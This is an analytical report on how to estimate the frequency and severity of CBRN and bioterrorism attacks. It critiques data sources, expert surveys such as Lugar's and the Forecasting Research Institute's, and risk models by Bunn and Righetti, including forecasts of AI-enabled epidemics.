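The size of attacks is even less regular than their timing. Clauset and Woodard studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The largest, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people in their data, nearly six times as many as the next largest, the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq. They asked whether the rest of the record should have led people to expect an attack that large.

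"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) removed 9/11 from its data and drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks. It fitted a curve to the deadlier attacks in each sample, describing how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. It then calculated the chance that a record of that length would include at least one attack as deadly as 9/11. The main curve was a power law with an exponent of 2.4, under which an attack ten times deadlier is about 25 times rarer. It gave a 30% chance, or 35% when the curve's starting point was also estimated from the data. Two other curves gave 19% and 11%. All three curves fit the data acceptably, so the record gives no reason to prefer one, and under none of them was 9/11 a freak event.

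*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 between 2012 and 2021. The result depended heavily on the assumed number of deadly attacks. At 2,000 a year, the chance was 19% to 46%, depending on the curve fitted to past attacks. At 400 a year, it was 4% to 12%. No attack in those years killed as many people as 9/11, but this is weak evidence about the method, because having no such attack was the more likely outcome even in the middle scenario of 2,000 attacks a year. One published response, a 2014 *Discussion* of the paper, objected more generally to predicting rare events from history alone.

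Distributions like this are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. With an exponent of 2.4, the deadliest tenth of the attacks that kill at least ten people account for about half of the deaths, and the deadliest hundredth for about a quarter. Most short records don't include any of the very largest attacks, so the average of past attacks usually underestimates h, the harm per success. START's average of about eight deaths per fatal CBRN attack is probably too low for this reason.

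For some attacks, the average number of deaths per attack may not be finite. Clauset and Woodard found a power-law exponent of 1.93 for attacks in which the attackers and the target came from different countries. A power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average, and the sample average keeps rising as the sample grows. A modeller therefore has to cap the deaths, and raising the cap from 3,000 to a million roughly doubles the average. The value of h then depends partly on how deadly the modeller thinks the worst possible attack would be.

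While the number of attacks rose twentyfold, the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. A modeller can therefore treat the frequency and severity of ordinary terrorism as separate problems, as the formula N × P × h assumes. This separation is doubtful for CBRN attacks. Clauset and Woodard say that chemical and biological attacks can be very large, but have been so rare at every size that they add little to the overall chance of a catastrophe.

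### Choosing the population

To calculate a rate per person, a modeller has to choose a population, and the sources give several. Suppose the modeller uses the 30 years to 2024 as the period and accepts the Department of Justice's conclusion that a single insider sent the 2001 anthrax letters. The numerator is then one attack.

The narrowest sensible population with a published size is the people the US government has approved to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses this work, counted 8,902 of them at the end of 2024. The widest sensible population is everyone with a science degree. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Measures of population with a bachelor's or an advanced degree* gives figures for American civilians aged 25 to 75 in 2023.

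| Population | People | Person-years over 30 years | Attacks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved to handle select agents | 8,902 | 267,000 | 3.7 |
| Highest degree in the life sciences | 3,253,000 | 98 million | 0.010 |
| Highest degree in any science or engineering field | 20,555,000 | 617 million | 0.0016 |

The first rate is 2,300 times the last. For a single event, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 220 times the lower end, so the choice of population changes the rate by a factor roughly ten times as large as that uncertainty.

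The figures are rough. The approval scheme began in 2003, after the letters, so nobody was in that population at the time of the attack, and the calculation assumes that each group stayed the same size for 30 years. The science graduates include 7.4 million people with social science degrees, who are no more able to make anthrax than anyone else. A second table from the same agency, *College graduates, by level of highest degree, minor field of highest degree*, lists 22.1 million science and engineering graduates, which lowers the rate by only 7%. The choice between rows changes the rate far more than errors of this size.

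As with the estimates of how many Americans have the skills, the choice of population doesn't matter as long as a modeller multiplies each rate by the population it was calculated from. The prediction can be badly wrong if the rate comes from one group and the population from another. Applying the rate for approved people to all science graduates predicts 77 anthrax attacks a year, while applying the graduates' rate to approved people predicts one every 69,000 years.

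A better method is to estimate separate rates for approved people and other graduates. Olvera counts one fatal attack by an approved person and none by the other 20.5 million graduates. The rate for approved people is 3.7 per million person-years, and the Poisson upper bound for the others is about 0.005. Separating the groups keeps the insider's attack from raising the estimate for people without the same access. The method assumes that the FBI identified the right person, and the interval for the insider rate still runs from 0.1 to 21 per million.

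Righetti's calculation shows how easily a rate can end up with a denominator that doesn't match its population. He converts two events per 30 years into two per 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. But he estimates that about 20 million people worldwide have a science degree and enough money for the equipment. Over 30 years, that is 600 million person-years, which would give 0.003 per million. His appendix also gets 0.01, but by dividing six or seven cases by about 630 million person-years. Both calculations are defensible guesses, but only the one in the appendix matches his stated population.

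### Attempts that nobody recorded

Everything so far assumes the list of cases is complete, but many foiled, abandoned and secret plots are probably missing from it. Righetti notes that American state and local authorities have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves, and they may prefer not to publicise some of them.

He gives ricin as his example. A public list contains about eight American incidents this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he spoke to felt strongly that people in the United States actually set out to use ricin more than ten times a year, which is over 30 times the listed rate. Chance cannot explain the gap, because eight events in 25 years give a 95% interval for the rate of about 0.14 to 0.63 a year.

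If the experts are right, there have been some 250 attempts and about 3% of them became public. The experts may instead be defining an attempt more loosely, for example by counting someone who buys seeds and reads instructions. Nobody outside government can check, since their reasons are probably in files they can't share. The public figure does look low beside the roughly 20 ricin cases in START's criminal database, but those come from all countries.

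Abandoned plots are probably the largest missing group. From case histories, studies of lone attackers and a survey, Righetti estimates that of every 100 people who work for a month on a biological weapon, about 32 would continue for three months and eight for a year. If the public record mostly includes people who kept going for a year, the actual number of one-month attempts is about twelve times the recorded number. His range for the share lasting a year is 2% to 30%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from three to 50. He also notes that START's database has only three cases at the earliest stage of plotting, which seems too few since most people presumably give up early.

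Missing cases also raise the Poisson upper bound. If only one attempt in ten becomes public, 50 years without a public attempt are compatible with up to 0.6 attempts a year, compared with 0.06 if every attempt becomes public.

At least some routine reporting covers insiders. In 2024 laboratories in the Federal Select Agent Program reported no thefts, and the programme referred 14 security matters to the FBI. It also refused access to 18 people after background checks, but the most common reason, in seven cases, was unlawful immigration status, so refusals are a poor measure of dangerous insiders. A single year without a theft is to be expected, since at 3.7 attacks per million person-years, a group of 8,902 people would have a 97% chance of a year without an attack.

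The FBI and its counterparts could show most directly how many cases are missing by publishing the total number of closed investigations in which someone had worked towards a CBRN weapon, with no case details. If they don't, researchers could compare two lists compiled separately. Suppose one has 20 cases, another has 15, and ten appear on both. The second list includes half the cases on the first, which suggests that it includes about half of all cases, so the true total is around 30. Researchers could make this comparison for the 1990s, which START and Carus both cover, but it would give a minimum because both relied on public sources and would tend to miss the same plots.

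Police searches made for unrelated reasons, like the one that uncovered the Southport attacker's ricin, offer another check. The share of violent offenders' homes in which police unexpectedly find a poison or the materials to make one would provide some evidence about people whom no informant or intelligence agency was watching.

Clauset and Woodard point out that their data include only attacks that happened, so their probabilities already reflect past policing and depend on it continuing. A modeller who adds foiled plots to N has to lower P to match, as with any other change of threshold.

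### Hoaxes, false alarms and inflated claims

Overcounting is easier to detect than undercounting, because a false case leaves a record. Counting the threats and hoaxes in Carus's list as real cases would alone inflate the total fourfold. Breiger and colleagues complain of a tendency to count events as CBRN terrorism that do not fit the category on inspection.

Some false alarms come from ordinary mistakes. Laboratories in the American approval scheme reported nine losses of dangerous material in 2024. Eight were record-keeping errors, and in the ninth case the laboratory recovered the missing material. A count based only on the initial reports would include all nine.

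Officials may exaggerate a threat to justify a budget, or because they announce a plot before anyone has tested the evidence. The 22 Chinese events that START lists for 1998 depend on one government's account. Attackers exaggerate too, as bin Laden did when he claimed to have a nuclear capability.

Researchers could measure this bias by following every publicly announced plot to its end and recording whether a laboratory confirmed the agent, whether prosecutors kept the CBRN charge, and whether a court convicted. The share that passed all three checks would be a correction factor for plots that are still only allegations, such as the 2025 case in Gujarat. Where suspects never reach trial, the next best check is confirmation from an independent source. When Carus checked the alleged terrorist cases, he could substantiate half of them, which suggests the size of the correction. Once a modeller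 has removed the hoaxes, overcounting probably inflates a rate by a factor of about two, while undercounting could shrink it by a factor of 30.

These errors don't cancel, because they involve different kinds of cases, and their effect on estimated deaths depends on how P changes. In the ricin example, if the true attempt rate is ten a year instead of 0.3 and the number of successful attacks is the same, the chance of success per attempt must be about 30 times lower. Expected deaths without AI don't change. If an AI system then doubled everyone's chance of success, the added deaths would also be the same with either attempt rate.

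But suppose the system raised every attempter's chance of killing many people to the same level, say 1%. Then 0.3 attempts a year would mean one such attack in about 330 years, and ten a year would mean one per decade. Unrecorded attempts are mostly by people who gave up or failed early, so they matter most if AI helps the least capable people.

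## Expert estimates of attack probability and how they have fared

Past cases are little help to modellers when an attack has never happened, or when most attempts go unrecorded. Modellers therefore also use *expert elicitation*, in which researchers ask a group of specialists or skilled forecasters the same carefully worded questions and collect their answers as probabilities. A former intelligence officer may know of plots that never reached a court, and a virologist can judge whether a technique has become easier since the last known attempt. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with events.

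### The Lugar survey

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), Richard Lugar, the Republican chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. They included a former defence secretary, a former CIA director and several weapons inspectors. Lugar left out officials then serving in the administration, so most respondents probably lacked current access to secret intelligence.

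| Attack | Five years: median | Five years: average | Ten years: median | Ten years: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological attack with "numerous fatalities" | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The averages are mostly higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year nuclear question thought an attack was certain. Another 13 answered in the fifties, compared with only one in the forties and one in the sixties. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), who re-analysed the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, suspect that many of the 13 wrote exactly 50%. Some may have meant that they had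 no idea. Together, the four and the 13 account for nearly half of the 29.2% average.

Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. He wanted to draw attention to the spread of these weapons, and he succeeded. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the survey, of which 105 use its results with little or no criticism. Some also misstated the results. An appendix in Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collects the citations, including a headline from Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, announcing a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade. Lugar had given "as much as 70%" for an attack of any of the four kinds, without explaining how he reached it. An academic paper in the same collection gives 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, but the survey question was about an attack anywhere in the world.

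Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal objected in 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate risk, because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. The survey allows a rough test of this, because Lugar also asked how many more countries would have nuclear weapons in 20 years. The average answer was 7.5. The only newcomer since then is North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006. Just three of the 63 people who answered had predicted fewer than two. Under a Poisson model with an expected value of 7.5, the chance of one newcomer or none is about 0.5%. The model is only approximate, because governments' decisions to build nuclear weapons influence one another, and those decisions are a different matter from terrorists' attempts. Still, the error is large and in the direction Bialik expected.

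### What quiet years reveal about a forecast

According to Booker and colleagues, none of the attacks in Lugar's questions had occurred by 2024. For the chemical question, this depends on the meaning of "numerous" in its wording, since Islamic State's mustard attack on Taza Khurmatu killed two children. The nuclear question has a clearer answer and makes a good worked example.

A quiet period should be judged by comparing how likely it was if the forecast was right with how likely it was if a rival forecast was right. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, commented in December 2009 that the five-year estimates would be valid only if 2010 turned out to be a terrible year. But a 16.4% chance of an attack means about a five in six chance of no attack.

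| Forecast for a nuclear attack | Chance per decade | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of Lugar's respondents | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lugar's average | 29.2% | 71% | 50% |
| Lugar's median | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| An invented sceptic | 1% | 99% | 98% |

The decade without an attack proved the four people who were certain of one wrong, but it does little to show which of the others was right. Someone who at first thought the average estimate and the sceptic's equally likely to be right should have put 58% on the sceptic's after ten years. After 20 years without an attack, the figure would be 66% if the yearly risk stayed the same.

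Booker and colleagues did a similar calculation, treating the experts' answers as a prior and updating it on the years without an attack. The ten-year estimate fell from 29.2% to 23.2%, and the five-year estimate from 16.4% to 12.8%. The ten-year change is equivalent to starting with a hypothetical record of 1.13 attacks in 3.87 decades and adding a decade without an attack. They offer the result only as an illustration because they doubt the quality of the prior.

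They also conclude that the experts predicted poorly, which the nuclear forecast alone doesn't support. One of their arguments is that the five-year averages imply only about a 50% chance of 15 years without an attack for each type, no better than a coin toss. But that is the chance of the quiet years if the experts were right, and an outcome with a 50% chance can't be strong evidence against the experts' estimates.

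Combining the four attack types gives a stronger test of the forecasts. If the risks were independent, the average ten-year forecasts would imply about a 20% chance of a decade with none of the four attacks, and a 4% chance of two such decades in a row. Leaving out the disputed chemical question raises the 20-year figure to 8%. Lugar noted that the risks are not independent, which makes a quiet period somewhat more likely than these figures suggest. The results therefore weaken the case for relying on the survey, but mainly for applying its rates to the second decade, which the experts weren't asked about.

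Higher estimates are easier to check. Arms Control Wonk (2007) reproduced testimony by Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, that the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, or perhaps 10%. The blogger, who also worried about nuclear terrorism, thought the chance was about ten times lower. Garwin's estimate covered a single year, so one year without an explosion was weak evidence against it. But if the annual chance had stayed at 20%, the chance of no explosion in the 19 years since would have been 1.4%. At 10%, it would have been 14%.

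### Bunn's model and Mueller's objection

When a forecaster gives only one probability for an attack, readers can't tell whether it depends on many attempts or on a high chance of success in each. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, separated the two in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), which lists the inputs for what he called one plausible case.

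| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Groups that want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of success | 2 |
| Chance that each makes a serious attempt in a given year | 30% |
| Chance that the attempt relies on theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, the black market, or a state | 20%, 30%, 30%, 20% |
| Chance that each of these routes succeeds, in the same order | 20%, 30%, 20%, 5% |
| Chance of turning what the group gets into a working bomb | 40% |
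| Chance of delivering and detonating it | 70% |

An attempt here means a significant effort to acquire a weapon or the material for one. Two groups, each with a 30% chance of an attempt each year, give an expected 0.6 attempts a year. Multiplying each route's share by its chance of success and summing gives a 20% chance of acquisition per attempt. Multiplying that by 40% and 70% gives a 5.6% chance that an attempt leads to an attack. The chance of an attack is then 3.4% a year, or 29% over a decade. Bunn put the damage from one attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss per decade is $1.17 trillion.

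The attempt rate has the most direct historical support of any input, but that support is thin. Bunn knew of three to six attempts in the previous 15 years. If there were two capable groups for most of that time, each made an attempt in 10% to 20% of years. He raised this to 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Without the adjustment, his model gives 11% to 21% per decade, so the adjustment accounts for between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of his headline figure.

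Bunn invited readers to try their own numbers. He calculated that halving the chances of acquiring material and of building a bomb would cut the risk to 8% per decade. His calculations contain two slips. One equation has 0.5 where his inputs and result require 0.05. In an example about better counterterrorism, he says the risk falls to 9.4%, but the inputs he describes give about 15%.

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks estimates of this kind are far too high. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009) he lists 20 obstacles a terrorist group would have to overcome, from obtaining the material without being caught or cheated to setting off the bomb. If a group had a 50% chance at each, which Mueller considers generous to the terrorists, its chance of overcoming all 20 would be about one in a million. If it had a one in three chance at each, its overall chance would be about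 one in 3.5 billion.

Bunn and Mueller both multiply probabilities, so their disagreement is about the odds at each step. To reach Bunn's 5.6% over 20 steps, a group would need an average chance of 87% at each one, against Mueller's 50%. Compounded over all 20, that difference changes the result by a factor of nearly 60,000. Even at Bunn's rate of six attempts per decade, Mueller's odds would give about one chance in 175,000 of success per decade.

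Mueller's result depends on how finely he divides the task. Splitting one obstacle into two and giving each a 50% chance halves the total, although the task is no harder. The steps are also linked, because a group with enough money, skill and discipline to pass the first ten is much more likely than average to pass the eleventh. A group that fails at one step may also be able to try again. These are reasons to raise the later odds, but they don't justify 87%.

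The record allows a limited test of Bunn's assumption that one attempt in five succeeds at the acquisition stage. No attempt is known to have succeeded at that stage, including al-Qaeda's contacts with Pakistani nuclear scientists. If Bunn's assumption is right, the chance of seeing no successes is 51% with three attempts and 26% with six. The result slightly favours Mueller, but it can't distinguish a 10% chance from one in a thousand. Bunn concedes that his figure for the black market may seem too high, and that he may have overstated how often terrorists would turn to a state.

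### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security used expert judgement on a much larger scale in its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, a computer model that ranked biological agents by the harm terrorists might do with them. The model represented an attack as a branching sequence of choices and outcomes, and specialists supplied many of the probabilities, including those for what terrorists would choose to do. A National Research Council committee reviewed the model in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and advised against using it for decisions until the department had corrected its faults.

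The committee's main objection was that the specialists had assigned fixed probabilities to the terrorists' choices, although terrorists adapt to defences. Suppose experts give a group a 60% chance of choosing agent A and a 40% chance of choosing agent B, and the government then stockpiles a perfect treatment for A. In a model with fixed probabilities, the estimated risk would fall by 60%. But a group that knew about the stockpile would choose B, and the actual risk might hardly fall.

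The committee recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent opponents who pursue their aims in light of the defences they observe. This is sound in principle, but it requires judging what the terrorists want and know. Assuming that terrorists choose the method most likely to work would have made it hard to predict the actions of Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, who sprayed a harmless liquid at six targets.

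The objection also affects N, because the number of attempts with a given weapon depends partly on how likely attackers think they are to succeed. Bunn partly allows for this. In his example, better security at nuclear sites cuts the risk over a decade from 29% to 14%, partly because he assumes that groups make 20% fewer attempts when their prospects are worse. If they made as many attempts as before, the risk would be 17%.

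### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is the largest exercise on AI and biological risk. In it, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters* (generalists with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI systems had gained particular abilities.

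| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

According to FRI's summary of the study, the superforecasters' results were similar. The safeguards in the last row were measures by AI companies against users who try to get round a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement that makers of synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

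Researchers will hardly be able to test these figures against events, because the chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% under the baseline and 98.5% under the virology scenario. But the participants also made forecasts that researchers could check sooner.

The experts underestimated the speed of AI progress. Most expected the abilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test as of April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's forecasts imply a present probability closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. But an expert surprised by how soon a model passed the test might reasonably decide that passing it means less than they had thought.

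Later evidence gives some support to that second reading. Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to mid-2025 language models improved people's laboratory skills, and FRI asked experts and superforecasters to predict the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology specialists. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that they had expected AI to help more. Respondents also thought that the chance of an outbreak would roughly double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI.

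The forecasters therefore seem to have underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. Both errors concern P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, so they don't show whether the forecasters were right about how many people would try.

The attempt rate is hard to recover from the forecasts, because 0.3% a year combines it with the chance of success. An expert who expects one attempt every two years, each with a 0.6% chance of causing such an epidemic, would give the same forecast as one who expects an attempt every 50 years with a 15% chance. The term "human-caused" also seems broad enough to include laboratory accidents, which involve no attempt.

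The influenza scenario gives a rough idea of the attempt rates that the median might imply. In that scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk. If non-experts could not have made the virus without AI, and one in ten of those who made it would cause an epidemic on this scale, each attempt would have a 5% chance of success. The added risk would then correspond to about one attempt every five years, or nearly two a year if only one in 100 would cause such an epidemic. Both proportions are invented, but experts who disagreed about them could easily give the same final forecast while assuming attempt rates that differ tenfold. Experts asked directly about attempts can also give figures far from the public record, as Righetti found with ricin.

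In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams and FRI report that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than biorisk experts did. The two groups were closest on natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%. Both groups can consult the long history of natural epidemics, so it makes sense that they would disagree more about threats that depend on people's intentions.

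### What experts add to a count

Experts can supply information that no database contains. Some have seen closed investigations, and many can estimate how a risk would change under conditions that have never existed, such as an AI system that helps half of novices make a virus. A well-run elicitation also shows how much experts disagree. Four of Lugar's respondents were sure of a nuclear attack within ten years and one was sure there would be none, which is more informative than the average of 29.2%.

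Asking more experts doesn't add evidence about terrorists, however. Booker and colleagues give a 95% interval of 10% to 25% for the average five-year nuclear forecast, using a formula that treats the 82 answers like 82 independent trials. If Lugar had polled 8,200 people and got the same average, the interval would have shrunk to less than one percentage point either side of it. FRI's published intervals similarly describe how precisely the survey measured the median expert's opinion, and the true risk could be well outside them.

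Experts also read the same histories and one another's work. Bunn's 29% and Lugar's average, which match almost exactly, are probably less independent than they appear. Bunn attributes the match to chance, but respondents to Lugar's survey had recommended one of Bunn's earlier reports when asked what to read, and Bunn later cited the survey as a source of well-informed opinion. Bunn's attempt rate depends on three to six known cases, with al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo prominent among them, and Lugar's respondents answered soon after al-Qaeda's plans became public.

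A modeller who averages a count from START's database with an expert survey may therefore count Aum and al-Qaeda twice and get too narrow a range. Booker and colleagues recommend asking experts to explain their reasoning and to give ranges instead of single numbers, which would at least show how much they rely on the same cases. A modeller could also ask experts only about what the count leaves out, such as the share of serious attempts that never become public.

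## How AI risk models use the attempt rate

Righetti's model of AI risk combines counts of past cases with expert judgement. He published it in 2025 through GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. It covers one scenario, which he calls lone wolf epidemic terrorism. In it, one to five people, acting without orders from a terrorist organisation or a state, engineer and release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Aum Shinrikyo falls outside the definition because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Righetti chose individuals partly because they are among the attackers least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to help them. Since he leaves out states, larger groups and other kinds of weapon, he suggests reading his result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

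### Six factors

The model multiplies six numbers:

people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti does this separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a science or engineering degree, and everyone else, counting only those who could afford the equipment. In the harm formula, N is the number of people times the attempt rate, P is the product of the three chances, and h is the number of deaths.

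| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Chance of making the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of overcoming practical obstacles, including the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
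| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

These figures come from his results section. Elsewhere in the report he gives 0.05% for the third group's laboratory success, and 33% or 50% for graduates' practical success. He also labels the third row as the share of people who would be caught, but the calculation only works if it is the share who would not be caught.

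The evidence is much better for some factors than for others. American statistics on degrees and wealth give a decent count of people, which he multiplies by about four to cover the world. Some of the experts he interviewed doubted that even a specialist could do the laboratory work outside their own field, while others thought most novices could. He checked his figures for laboratory success against error rates in other skilled work, including surgery and gliding. For the practical obstacles, his comparisons included 32 plots to assassinate American presidents, two of which injured the target, and 23 elaborate robberies, five of which failed. He multiplies three judgements to get a 16% chance of an epidemic, which he rounds up to 20%. He bases the number of deaths on the record of natural epidemics.

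### A month's effort

The fourth factor is the attempt rate, which Righetti calls the radicalization rate. It counts only people who make a sustained effort for at least a month in a given year. He set this threshold to exclude people who would tell a pollster that an epidemic might be good for the world but would not act on that view.

A month is a low threshold for a project that would take most people much longer, so most attempts in his model end when the person gives up. He accounts for this in the chance of laboratory success, using his estimate of how quickly people give up. Two of his sources for that estimate were reviews by Hadshar, who read accounts of 13 CBRN plots and 14 plots by lone attackers and judged how long each had lasted. At least 46% of the CBRN plots lasted three months or more, and at least 23% lasted a year or more. For the lone attackers, many of whom used explosives,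 the figures were 67% and 7%. Many of the plots ended in arrest and might otherwise have lasted longer.

He combined survey answers about persistence and skill and found that people who keep going for at least a year account for 63% of the laboratory successes among science graduates. He estimates that about one attempter in twelve lasts that long. If an attempt means at least a year's work, his attempt rates should therefore be divided by about twelve, and the chance of success per attempt raised to match.

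### Four sources for the rate

Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that very few people want to cause an epidemic. A bomb serves most terrorists' aims better, and an infectious disease would also kill the people they claim to fight for. That may be why al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on weapons that do not spread. But a lone attacker has fewer allies to protect, and some ideologies welcome human extinction. Several experts thought that attempts might be "once-in-a-generation" events.

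He estimated this from past CBRN cases, other kinds of violence, the size of extremist movements, and a survey. The appendix to his report gives these rates.

| Comparison | One case per | Per million people per year | How he uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| START's cases of individuals seeking biological agents other than toxins | 100 million person-years | 0.01 | Roughly right |
| Hadshar's review of organisations | 450 million | 0.002 | Minimum |
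| Plots to assassinate US presidents | 400 million | 0.0025 | Close to a best guess |
| People who wanted to kill everyone | 140 to 800 million | 0.001 to 0.007 | Minimum |
| Airline pilots who crashed on purpose | 3 million | 0.3 | Maximum |
| US mass shootings (public ones only) | 12 million (66 million) | 0.08 (0.015) | Maximum |
| US serial killers | 3 to 20 million | 0.05 to 0.3 | Maximum |
| Extremist beliefs | 2.1 billion | 0.0005 | Minimum |
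| Survey: biology PhDs | 100,000 | 10 | Maximum |
| Survey: people without that expertise | 10 million | 0.1 | Maximum |

**Past CBRN cases.** Hadshar's list of groups that might have pursued a pandemic agent includes Aum Shinrikyo, R.I.S.E., al-Qaeda, Islamic State, the Aryan Republican Army, some unnamed Christian millenarian groups, and the World Islamic Front for Fighting Jews and Christians. Her total of about 2.5 cases would follow if Aum counted as one case and each of the six weaker cases as a quarter, though Righetti doesn't explain the weighting.

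Righetti's list of cases fits his model poorly. The only strong case is a group that his definition excludes, and al-Qaeda and Islamic State are also far too large to be lone wolves. The World Islamic Front seems to be the alliance that bin Laden announced in 1998, in which case the list includes al-Qaeda twice. R.I.S.E., which two students founded, comes closest to the kind of attacker he is modelling. Righetti also divides the cases by the 21 million graduates who could afford the equipment. Even if organisations show how often people with the right motive appear, since each has to start with somebody who wants mass death, that person would be one among several billion people rather than one among those graduates.

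Other crimes, such as mass shootings, provide plenty of cases for comparison, but somebody has to judge how much rarer epidemic terrorism is. Righetti thinks it is probably more than ten times rarer than any of these crimes. He also suspects that many attempts never reach the public record, so he uses the rate of presidential assassination plots as his estimate. The choice is reasonable because both crimes require a rare motive and some planning, but there is no way to test it.

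He also looked at 15 case histories, collected by the philosopher Émile Torres, of people who wanted to destroy all or nearly all of humanity. He considers about three of them close matches and estimates that between 0.5 and 3 science graduates in a generation would try to cause an epidemic if they could.

**Extremist beliefs.** Here Righetti starts with the roughly 450,000 Americans he estimates hold beliefs whose extreme version could justify an epidemic, such as the view that humanity deserves to die out. Pollsters don't measure such groups, so he compared their online forum sizes and related search volumes with those of mainstream movements that have been polled. He then assumed that between 2% and 8% support the violent version. To estimate what share of those supporters would act, he used crime figures for American jihadists and far-right extremists and for British environmental protesters.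 Finally, he guessed that between 10% and 50% of those who acted would aim for a pandemic.

The median estimate is one attempt every ten years among 210 million American adults. The 90% range runs from one every seven months to one every 180 years, a reasonable width for an estimate that depends on a long chain of guesses. He treats the estimate as a minimum because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people with no ideology.

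The Forecasting Research Institute's specialists and superforecasters estimated what proportion of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. Two respondents' answers implied one person in a thousand, which Righetti calls absurd. The more typical answers are also hard to reconcile with events. If one in 100,000 biology PhDs tried each year, that group alone would make 1.5 attempts a year, leading to a release about every five years at the success chances in Righetti's model. Some releases might die out unnoticed, but nobody has reported one, so he was right to give the survey little weight.

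### The rates he chose

Righetti chose rates of 0.3 attempts per million people per year for biology PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. For the first two groups, his 90% credible interval runs from a tenth of the rate to ten times it.

He gives PhDs the highest rate because they are more likely to think of using a virus and to believe they would succeed, and he cites Bruce Ivins as an example. The argument is plausible, but no count of cases supports a figure of 0.3, and he otherwise discounts the survey answers that point in the same direction. The PhD rate matters a great deal because PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk in the model before AI is added.

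Two comparisons from his appendix make the rates look high. His rate for graduates is one attempt per 33 million person-years, twice the rate at which American adults carry out public mass shootings. His rate for PhDs is about the same as the rate at which airline pilots crash on purpose. Yet he expects epidemic terrorism to be more than ten times rarer than either crime. Some of the gap is justified, because the crime figures include only people who went through with it, whereas his attempts include everyone who gave up after a month.

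His results do not include the number of attempts a year that the model assumes. He first multiplies the number of people by their chances of success, which gives 89,000 people who could make a virus and get away with it, and then applies the attempt rate. Multiplying the number of people by the attempt rate first would give the number of attempts.

| Group | Attempts per year | Successful releases per year |
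|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.045 | 0.0060 |
| Science graduates | 0.6 | 0.0016 |
| Others | 2.0 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 2.6 | 0.0081 |

At 2.6 attempts a year, there would have been 79 in the past 30 years. By Righetti's reading, the record contains about two comparable cases from that period, and the experts who said once in a generation would have expected one or two. Most of the difference comes from the third group, and Righetti's two cases include only people with degrees. But START lists only 13 individuals, of any education level, who sought a biological agent other than a toxin. Even if all 13 had wanted to cause an epidemic, the model would still assume about six times as many attempts as the record shows.

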